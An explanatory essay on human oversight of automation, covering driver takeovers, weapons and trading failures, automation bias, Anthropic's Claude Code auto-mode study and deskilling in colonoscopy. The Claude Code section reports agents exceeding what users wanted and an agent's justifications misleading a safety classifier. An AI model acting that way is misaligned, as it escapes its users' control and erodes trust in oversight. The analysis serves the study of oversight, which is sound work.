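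This doesn't mean that four in five of these drivers did badly, because time to collision can keep falling while a driver brakes hard enough to avoid a crash. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, which gives a time to collision of 3 seconds. If the driver brakes so that the closing speed drops by 2 metres per second every second, the gap never falls below 5 metres. The time to collision still falls to 2.2 seconds over the first 2.8 seconds of braking, and only then rises.

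The reason is that preventing a collision takes less braking than making the time to collision rise. If *c* is the closing speed and *s* the gap, the driver must decelerate relative to the car ahead at a rate of at least *c*²/2*s* to avoid hitting it, but the time to collision starts to rise only when that rate exceeds *c*²/*s*. In the example, those figures are 1.7 and 3.3 metres per second squared. Wang and Zhou also could not observe what would have happened if the drivers had left the assistance on. Their data do show that a conflict often continues for seconds after a person takes control, so a safety case that covers only the time until the driver first brakes leaves out much of the danger.

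A crash in China shows a quick reaction that came too late. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h in Anhui province with its motorway assistant engaged when it reached a stretch of roadworks. Gizmochina (2025) gives the sequence from the vehicle data that Xiaomi submitted to police:

- 22:44:24: the system detected an obstacle, issued a warning and began to slow down;
- 22:44:25: the driver took control, steered left and braked at 31%;
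- 22:44:26: the driver steered slightly right and braked at 38%;
- between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28: the car hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h.

All three people in the car died, according to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*. The driver took over within about a second, well under the average takeover time in experiments. Fortune (2025) reports that the car had issued earlier alerts because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel, so the driver may have had little idea of the road ahead.

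At 116 km/h, a car covers 32 metres a second. A driver who took one second to react and then braked fully would need about 97 metres to stop on a dry road. The warning came roughly 60 to 130 metres before the barrier, so even that driver might have hit it, though at a lower speed.

### A minute, 45 minutes and 20 seconds

More time to decide doesn't guarantee a better decision. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, and the battery received no signal identifying it as friendly. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary.

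The soldiers followed their rules of engagement. But their training had focused on recognising generic threats, not false alarms, and they had poor communications with other units that might have known about the Tornado. A minute was too little time to find out what the object was. The summary also concluded that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the object had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the soldiers. Ten days later, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

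On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital began using new trading software that a technician had failed to copy to one of its eight servers. When the market opened, old code on that server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

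Nobody could have reviewed those trades one by one, but three-quarters of an hour was ample time to switch off a server. Knight's staff spent it looking for the cause. Because they did not understand the fault, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers malfunction as well and increased the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them.

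Reviews of military targets may be short for reasons other than a lack of time. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the check was mainly to confirm that the target was male. They put the system's error rate at about 10%. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examine every target independently.

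If the officers' account is accurate, their superiors could have given them more than 20 seconds to check each target, whereas the driver of the SU7 could not have had more time. Many of the strikes they described hit people in their homes, whom the army could have investigated for hours or days first. Checking a target's sex also cannot catch the most important error here, which is marking a male civilian as a fighter.

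### Setting limits beforehand

People can also control a machine in advance by deciding where, when and how far it may act. US policy on autonomous weapons relies heavily on this. The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get input from the operator. The directive sets no minimum time for human judgement and does not require a person to approve each shot.

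Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption makes sense because such attacks leave little time for review, but it means that the weapons that give operators the least time to react can be developed and used without that approval.

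Automatic limits would have worked well at Knight. The account that collected the runaway trades had a $2 million limit, but the firm relied on people watching a screen and had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. An automatic cut-off at that amount could have ended the episode within moments, without anyone understanding the fault.

The Patriot was already limited to targets that met its criteria for a hostile missile, and the Tornado met them. A 2005 US Defense Science Board report observed that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, it faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft, which flew about 41,000 sorties. Whoever sets such limits has to foresee the conditions of use, and a mistake in the limits affects every case until someone notices.

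Regulators have set limits in advance so that drivers don't have to make the most urgent decisions. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 automated lane keeping, allows the system only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. The car must be able to stop by itself for a blocked lane at any speed the system is allowed to operate at. It keeps driving after it requests a takeover, and if the driver doesn't respond, it begins a controlled stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It may suppress the driver's steering or braking if that input is about to cause a collision.

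China will have a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars from July 2027. 蔺 (2026) reports in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* that the system must drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person, and that Level 3 cars must monitor whether the driver is able to take over. Under rules like these, the SU7's driver would not have been the last safeguard against hitting the barrier. But the standard does not cover Level 2 assistance, where drivers still have to catch the car's mistakes.

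Tight limits can also mean that drivers rarely get to use a system. BMW's Level 3 system worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes both companies' withdrawal to high costs and too few situations in which drivers could use the technology. Both are concentrating instead on advanced Level 2 systems, in which the driver must watch the road again. Another option is to remove the need for a driver to take over. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, including a shared method for validating the vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Human judgement is then exercised by the officials who approve the system, long before any journey.

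### Slowing the machine down

A forced pause gives people more time to react instead of moving the decision. US stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day before mid-afternoon, and they pause single stocks whose prices move too far too fast. Even a five-second pause can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in a major futures contract for that long. Regulators found that selling pressure eased, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. The pause interrupted a cycle of programs reacting to one another, though it was too short for a committee to deliberate.

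A pause works only if its trigger detects the right problem. The overall market barely moved on the morning of Knight's failure, so the market-wide halt was irrelevant. Knight needed a halt triggered by its own losses or order volume.

Pausing for human review works only if the danger pauses too. An exchange can stop all trading at once, but a Patriot crew cannot stop an incoming missile. The crew can only hold fire, which uses up the time they have left to defend themselves. Slowing a car does give a person more time to react, but stopping in a motorway lane endangers the vehicles behind. Regulation No. 157 therefore requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest, changing lanes to get there if it can do so safely. By +972's account, the officers using Lavender faced none of these obstacles. Requiring ten minutes per name would have slowed the army, but in most cases it would not have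 exposed anyone to an immediate attack.

### Making actions reversible

A late review may be good enough if someone can undo the action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for deciding how much autonomy AI should have in software security, including reversibility and time pressure, and gives humans a last-resort power to halt the system. Machines in this field already work too fast for a person to approve their actions first. In a 2016 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found, exploited and patched software flaws in seconds. The framework still needs testing, but its reasoning is easy to follow for a program that disconnects a suspicious laptop from a company network. If the alarm was false, someone reconnects the laptop an hour later and its owner has lost an hour's work.

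The same action can be much harder to undo in other settings. Disconnecting a computer that controls a hospital's infusion pumps may harm a patient before anyone reads the alert, and reconnecting it does not reverse the harm. A company would have to sort actions by their effects, because the command is the same in both cases.

Exchanges can cancel trades that are clearly wrong, but they cancelled Knight's in only six stocks, where prices had moved furthest. Other investors had bought and sold in good faith, and cancelling every trade would have passed Knight's loss on to them. No one can undo a missile hitting an aircraft or a bomb hitting a house, but earlier steps can still be reversible. An army can remove a name from a target list at any time before the strike, provided that someone looks at the list again.

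## Why reviewers miss errors: complacency and automation bias

Reviewers often miss mistakes even when they have the time and knowledge to catch them. Psychologists were studying this problem in pilots and control-room operators decades before coding agents existed, and they distinguish several causes.

### Complacency, bias and fatigue

*Automation complacency* means checking a system less because it has usually been right. If a radiologist knows of no mistakes her bleed detector has made in six months, she may start to glance at the scans it marks as clear instead of going through them slice by slice.

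*Automation bias* is following a system's advice over other evidence, or missing what the system did not flag. Suppose the detector reports a bleed with 92% probability, but the radiologist can see that the same bright spot appears on last year's scan and is probably a harmless calcification. If she reports a bleed anyway, she makes a commission error, whereas overlooking a visible bleed that the detector did not mark is an omission error.

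*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes with repeated approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* applies the term to developers whose coding agent asks permission before it runs commands or changes files. A developer may read the first ten commands carefully but approve the sixtieth as soon as it appears.

Complacency affects how hard a reviewer looks, while automation bias affects what she concludes. The radiologist with the calcification compared two scans and still deferred to the machine. Fatigue doesn't require trust in the system, because sixty boxes can wear down even a developer who thinks the agent is unreliable. In practice the three overlap, and omission errors often result from complacency. All three can affect someone whose skills are intact, so they differ from the loss of skill through lack of practice that the psychologist Lisanne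 Bainbridge described in 1983.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and attributed both to how people allocate attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. The person shifts attention to the manual tasks and away from the automated one, which seems to be working without help.

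In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for faults. When the system missed faults at a constant rate, the volunteers caught only about a third of the missed faults. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about four-fifths. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

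Moving attention this way is sensible up to a point, since nobody can watch everything. But a reviewer who stops checking a system also stops learning whether it still works. If she misses a failure that does no visible harm, she trusts the system as much as before and has no reason to start checking again.

Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias depends on processes similar to those behind complacency. People can rely on advice on a screen instead of searching for information, and they can also look straight at a contradicting reading without taking it in. Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

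The AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is easy to provide, but on this evidence it won't do much by itself. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) reach a similar view of hospitals in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*. They argue that vigilance is unreliable, so designers have to build systems that support it.

### Failing to see the danger and failing to object

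A reviewer can let a harmful output through because she can't tell it from a harmless one, or because she suspects it is harmful but doesn't object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, by Langer, Baum and Schlicker, uses signal detection theory to distinguish these two causes.

The theory treats each output as giving the reviewer an impression of danger, which is stronger on average for harmful outputs but varies from one to the next. She objects when the impression passes her threshold. Two rates describe the results. The hit rate *H* is the share of harmful outputs she rejects, which is the same thing as the detection rate. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of harmless outputs she rejects. If the impressions follow two normal distributions with the same spread, then

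*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean. *d′* measures how well she tells harmful from harmless, and is zero for someone who decides at random. *c* measures her threshold, and a high value means she lets most things through.

Two reviewers can have the same detection rate for opposite reasons:

| | Poor discrimination | Lax threshold |
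|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs rejected | 14% | 14% |
| Harmless outputs rejected | 3% | About 1 in 44,000 |
| *d′* | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Harmless outputs rejected if the reviewer objected often enough to catch 89% | About 67% | About 4% |

Telling the reviewer with the lax threshold to object more often would work well. If the reviewer with poor discrimination got the same instruction, she would block two-thirds of the good work, because she can't tell which outputs are flawed. She needs better information or more time, or she needs to read the outputs if she has been skipping them.

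Fatigue and complacency mostly damage discrimination, the ability to tell errors from correct output, because someone who hasn't read a command can't judge it. Automation bias can also affect the threshold, the amount of evidence a reviewer needs before contradicting the machine. The radiologist who reported a bleed against her own reading of the scan had evidence that the machine was wrong, but she wanted more before she would contradict it.

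### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest test of people approving an AI agent's commands. In auto mode, a classifier (a separate AI model that checks each risky action) handles most of the approvals users used to give by hand. Anthropic wanted to know whether the classifier was at least as safe as an average user.

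It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment made for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the dangerous command did no damage.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The head-to-head figures make it possible to fill in the rest:

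| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Having testers check every command after the classifier would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, a very small gain for the attention of 1,053 people. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands the classifier missed tended to be harder for people too. A company that adds a second reviewer and assumes the two will make unrelated mistakes will overestimate the benefit.

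The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in sessions, stopping about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than track anyone's decline. People who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start. Still, both fatigue and complacency would produce a fall like this, and the 400 code reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* also approved more as they gained experience.

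Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use; an earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. About 62% of users have turned the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

Yet users of the same product reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A plan comes once, before the work starts, and concerns what the developer wants, whereas a permission prompt about a line of shell code interrupts her in the middle of something else. Neither rate measures how well people catch errors, since someone may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach. But the rates are evidence against the idea that users will agree to anything.

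### How far to trust the result

The testers were not working on their own code. A developer whose own customer database is at stake has more reason to read a deletion command than someone paid to complete a study. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and a developer with a deadline has more to distract her. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so 13.6% could be too low or too high for ordinary work.

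Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. Without this false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate *d′* or tell whether the testers failed to recognise the danger or saw it and approved the command anyway. They might have done the latter if they thought the test environment was a sandbox.

The classifier's score also needs to be read alongside how often it wrongly blocks harmless commands, because a program that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. In the same tests, it missed 9 of 52 real cases (17%) in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger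 but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to.

Anthropic also sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping for approval. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. The company did not publish the list of dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether a careful developer would have found them as clearly dangerous as Anthropic did.

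It did look for the same difference outside the experiment. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical. If the safety systems also flag dangerous actions that the classifier then blocks, that alone would add harmless sessions to the auto mode group.

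None of this comes close to closing a gap of 75 percentage points. Even if developers caught four times as much on their own projects as the testers did, they would catch 54%. But the experiment compares a classifier with people who are clicking through prompts. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

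### Is it reasonable to approve almost everything?

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. But most commands are harmless, and a good reviewer should approve harmless commands. Suppose an agent asks to run 1,000 commands, of which 2 are dangerous:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands rejected | Harmless commands rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 2 | 0 | 99.8% |
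| Catches everything but is overcautious | 2 | 28 | 97% |
| Rejects 30 commands at random | 0.06 on average | 29.94 on average | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Classifier with the error rates from Anthropic's earlier tests | 1.7 on average | 4 on average | 99.4% |

The overcautious reviewer, who stops every dangerous command, has the same approval rate as the reviewer who rejects at random and stops almost none. The classifier has a higher approval rate than Claude Code's users. A 97% approval rate is therefore not evidence that reviewers are careless, nor would a lower rate be evidence that they had improved.

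When harmful outputs are common, a high approval rate can show that reviewers are missing many of them. If reviewers reject a share *r* of all outputs and a share *p* is harmful, their detection rate cannot exceed *r*/*p*. If they reject 3% and 10% are harmful, at least 70% of the harmful outputs get through. But if only 2 in 1,000 commands are dangerous, the same 3% rejection rate gives a limit of 1,500%, which rules out nothing. Measuring the detection rate requires knowing which commands were dangerous, which is why Anthropic planted them.

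A stronger version of the objection is that not reading is a sensible use of time. Suppose reading a command takes 20 seconds, which costs 33 cents at $60 an hour, and raises the chance of stopping a dangerous one from zero to 90%. If 2 in 1,000 commands are dangerous, reading pays when the average harm from a dangerous command is above about $185. The objection therefore holds for a command that might spoil an hour of the developer's work, but not for one that might delete a company's customer records. It is reasonable for a developer to skim the file listings and read the deletions, but the testers didn't do that, since they approved most of the commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

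Rarity also affects how much suspicion should be enough to object. In signal detection theory, a reviewer who wants to keep total losses down should object when the evidence favours danger by more than

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a needless rejection / cost of a missed danger)

to one. At 2 in 1,000 the first factor is 499. If a needless rejection costs $1 and a missed danger $50, she should object only when what she sees is about ten times as likely to come from a dangerous command as from a harmless one. If a missed danger costs $500, she should object to anything that looks even slightly more like a dangerous command. A lax threshold can be correct, then, but only for someone who has looked at the command and knows roughly what a mistake would cost.

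The developer spends the 20 seconds, but her employer or its customers often bear the cost of the lost data. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations will find it harder and more expensive to motivate reviewers as AI becomes more reliable. On the figures above, an employer who paid a bonus for each danger caught would have to offer about $185 to make reading worth the developer's while. If a better model cut dangerous commands to 2 in 10,000, the bonus would have to be about $1,850, because she would earn it a tenth as often.

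Even the fall from 17% to 5% could be partly reasonable. A tester who has seen 50 harmless commands in a row has learned that danger is rare in this job, and so reads less. If that is the right explanation, the testers weren't being lazy, but the detection rate is just as low, and the approval step protects an employer's database no better.

### Doctors and a failing AI

Reviewing shell commands is an extreme case, with many small decisions and reviewers who have little at stake. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested a slower task that was more familiar to the participants. They asked 48 people with medical training to classify 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. Participants could listen to each recording as often as they liked, and the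 researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

In fact, the researchers had edited the AI's advice so that it got worse. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the sound and the picture of the sound wave also came from different recordings, as an extra clue that something had broken.

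Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they were less accurate than the AI, so they were overruling some correct advice. In the later blocks they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working without it.

The last block is the easiest to interpret because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so every correct answer meant rejecting its advice. Participants rejected the bad advice 58% of the time and followed it 42% of the time. Their 58% is far better than the 13.6% of the coding testers, but tossing a coin would have scored 50%. Anyone who realised the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by reversing its answers.

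Few of the 48 realised that the system had become less reliable. Afterwards, 6 mentioned it without prompting, and when the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 18 said it had.

Half the participants worked under *cognitive forcing*, which makes people form their own view before they see the AI's answer. They classified each heartbeat, saw the advice and could then change their answer. The researchers expected this group to resist bad advice better. Over the whole experiment it did no better than the group that saw the advice first, and in the last block it did worse, with 52% correct against 65%. That block had only ten recordings, each group had 24 people whose scores varied widely, and a simple comparison of the groups on that block alone gives a *p*-value of about 0.09. The trial is therefore poor evidence that forcing does harm, though it is good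 evidence that forcing didn't help here.

The forcing group seems to have gone wrong by losing confidence in their own judgment. The answers they gave before seeing any advice stayed about as accurate throughout, but they grew less confident in them, and this confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate system concluded that they were the problem. Having people answer first is a safeguard only if they are willing to keep their answer when the AI disagrees.

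Earlier experiments were more encouraging. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes work at Harvard in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance. People already inclined to think problems through benefited most. According to the article, users of consumer products and people making routine decisions tend to abandon designs that demand effort. The design in the heart-sound trial failed even though participants couldn't abandon it.

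Of the "physicians" in the sample, 37.5% were final-year medical students and only about a tenth were cardiologists, though accounting for experience did not change the results. Participants saw no patients and had no notes to consult. Everyone completed the four blocks in the same order, so tiredness could explain some of the decline, although the forcing group's steady unaided accuracy is evidence against that. A real fault might be harder to notice than this one, which took the system from 90% to zero within 40 recordings. For example, a hospital's detector might drop from 96% to 88% over a year, with a different doctor seeing each mistake.

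### Whether explanations help

An obvious remedy is to have the AI give its reasons, so that the reviewer can find any flaws in them. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this by analysing 3,002 decisions from 228 evaluators, who were screening 48 real entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: alone, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

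Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. They also made better decisions than people working alone. Adding a rationale to the recommendation made them comply more but did not improve their decisions further.

The effect depended on the kind of question. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), the rationale made no significant difference when the AI failed an entry on criteria that evaluators could check against facts. On criteria that required personal judgement, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. Experts and non-experts reacted alike. Mouse tracking showed that evaluators who engaged more with a factual objection were more likely to overrule it, particularly when it came with a rationale. Explanations may therefore help reviewers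 when they can verify them, but otherwise persuade them to follow the AI.

Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports from the newest version of the study that rationales led evaluators to reject substantially more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. Evaluators who saw rationales made fewer of what the researchers call productive overrides, in which a person correctly rejects bad advice. The panel's opinion is the only measure of quality here, and an unconventional idea that the panel liked might still have failed. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A newer model would probably make fewer bad recommendations, but there is no reason to expect its rationales for the bad ones to be less convincing.

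Other experiments also found that explanations don't make people better at catching errors, but their results differ on whether explanations make people more compliant. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, without making people better at telling them apart. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations of varying persuasiveness made no meaningful difference to accuracy compared with a prediction alone. An exploratory analysis gave tentative evidence that the most persuasive explanations made it harder to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

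Eye tracking gives some idea of why. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), when an AI explained its suggested changes to a shift plan, reviewers spent time looking at the explanation and less time looking at the plan. They said they valued the explanations. They did not accept more suggestions, so the shift in attention did no measurable harm, but it took time they could have spent checking the plan.

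Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources or when its explanation contained contradictions. Readers can check for both, however well the explanation reads.

Anthropic had to deal with the same weakness in its classifier. An agent can give a plausible justification for a dangerous command, such as claiming that the user has already implicitly approved it, and a classifier that reads the justification may accept it. The company therefore removes the agent's messages and tool outputs, and shows the classifier only the user's requests and the agent's commands. The classifier did worse at catching actions that went too far when Anthropic left that material in. Developers who approve commands by hand usually see the agent's messages, including any such justifications.

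## Whether relying on AI wears away professional skill

Complacency and automation bias can lead even a skilled reviewer to miss an error. But a reviewer who has relied on AI for years may also have lost some of her skill, and then paying closer attention won't be enough to catch errors.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic argument that automation wears away skill is about industrial control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, and then leave the operators the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Usually the operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

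Taking over from an automated system requires skills that plant operators rarely practise. An operator who is out of practice at manual control may mistime adjustments and overcorrect, so that a temperature swings back and forth around its target. The operator then can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong. Diagnosing a fault also requires knowing how the plant behaves. People recall such knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and classroom lessons can't replace trying things and seeing what happens.

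Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they have to be better than usual at a job they have hardly done lately. The less often a system fails, the less practice they get, and if it fails only every five years they get almost none. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

She also worried that the next generation of operators would have no experience of running plants by hand. The automated plants of the early 1980s relied on supervisors who had that experience. Her five-page paper is an argument based on other people's studies and doesn't estimate how fast skills fade.

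### Lost skill, missing skill and less effort

*Deskilling* is losing an ability through lack of practice, as when a radiologist who could find small brain bleeds unaided ten years ago no longer can. *Never-skilling* is failing to acquire an ability because a tool did the practice work from the start. For example, a trainee who has only ever seen scans with the suspect regions highlighted may never have learned to find bleeds unaided.

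People may also do worse without AI simply because they put in less effort. A radiologist who can still find small bleeds may miss one when the AI detector is down, because she goes through the images as quickly as she does when it is running. She needs a reminder that she has no backup rather than retraining.

A single test on the day the AI disappears can't tell these cases apart. A better study would test everyone without AI at the start, then assign people at random to work with or without it for several months. It would then test both groups unaided, with a bonus for accuracy so that everyone has a reason to try, and test them again after some weeks of unaided work. The results to expect from the AI group are different in each case:

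| | Unaided score at the start | Unaided score after months with AI, with a bonus | After weeks of unaided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | High | Low | Recovers faster than a beginner learns |
| Never-skilling | Low | Low | Improves at a beginner's pace |
| Less effort | High | High | High |

None of the studies below did all of this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that such evidence is scarce because controlled experiments can measure whether people learn only on a small scale, and usage logs, which cover many people, record only what they do with AI.

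### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling among professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detector in late 2021. From then on, doctors did some examinations with the AI and some without it, depending on the date. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

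The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of the 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5; summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

The doctors did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, and they found cancer in 0.8% of examinations before and 1.2% after. But advanced growths are rare, and the margin of error is wide enough that the rate at which doctors found them could have risen or fallen by nearly half.

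The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may therefore have been more tired or had less time. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. Those times would have shown whether doctors were hurrying.

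The patients also changed. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, and men are more likely to have adenomas, so that shift on its own should have led doctors to find more. By the raw figures, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the fall was 31%.

Osmani doubts such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study that fits this explanation, in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when an AI detector was on. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI to mark a growth may search less actively even on days without it. The Polish study can't show whether detection would have recovered, because the doctors kept using AI on other days.

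If the drop is real, it also affects how to interpret other research. A review of 44 randomised trials found adenoma detection rates of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether some of that gap could be because doctors in the trials had got worse at working without AI. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without knowing which doctors in each trial had already used AI.

### Three years in Japan

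*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years and found no decline. The centre installed AI in half its examination units and divided patients equally between the rooms. The analysis matched 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it. The journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

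Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was introduced kept improving in unaided examinations. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called the result reassuring but cautioned that it came from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system. The study excluded novices, so it offers no evidence about never-skilling.

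The doctors could still have lost skill without it showing in their results. They all worked with AI some of the time, so nobody knows how much they would have improved without it. But some doctors probably started above 25% by luck, and their results should have fallen back towards the average. The group improved anyway, which is hard to reconcile with a large loss of skill.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raised a different concern about the same data. Doctors had found significantly more large adenomas without AI than with it, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. Henry and East suggested that the AI distracts doctors from dangerous growths with trivial ones. This harm would occur while doctors are using the AI, unlike deskilling, which appears when they work without it.

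In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, large enough for a doctor to see without help. They thought it more likely that the matching had missed differences between the two groups of patients.

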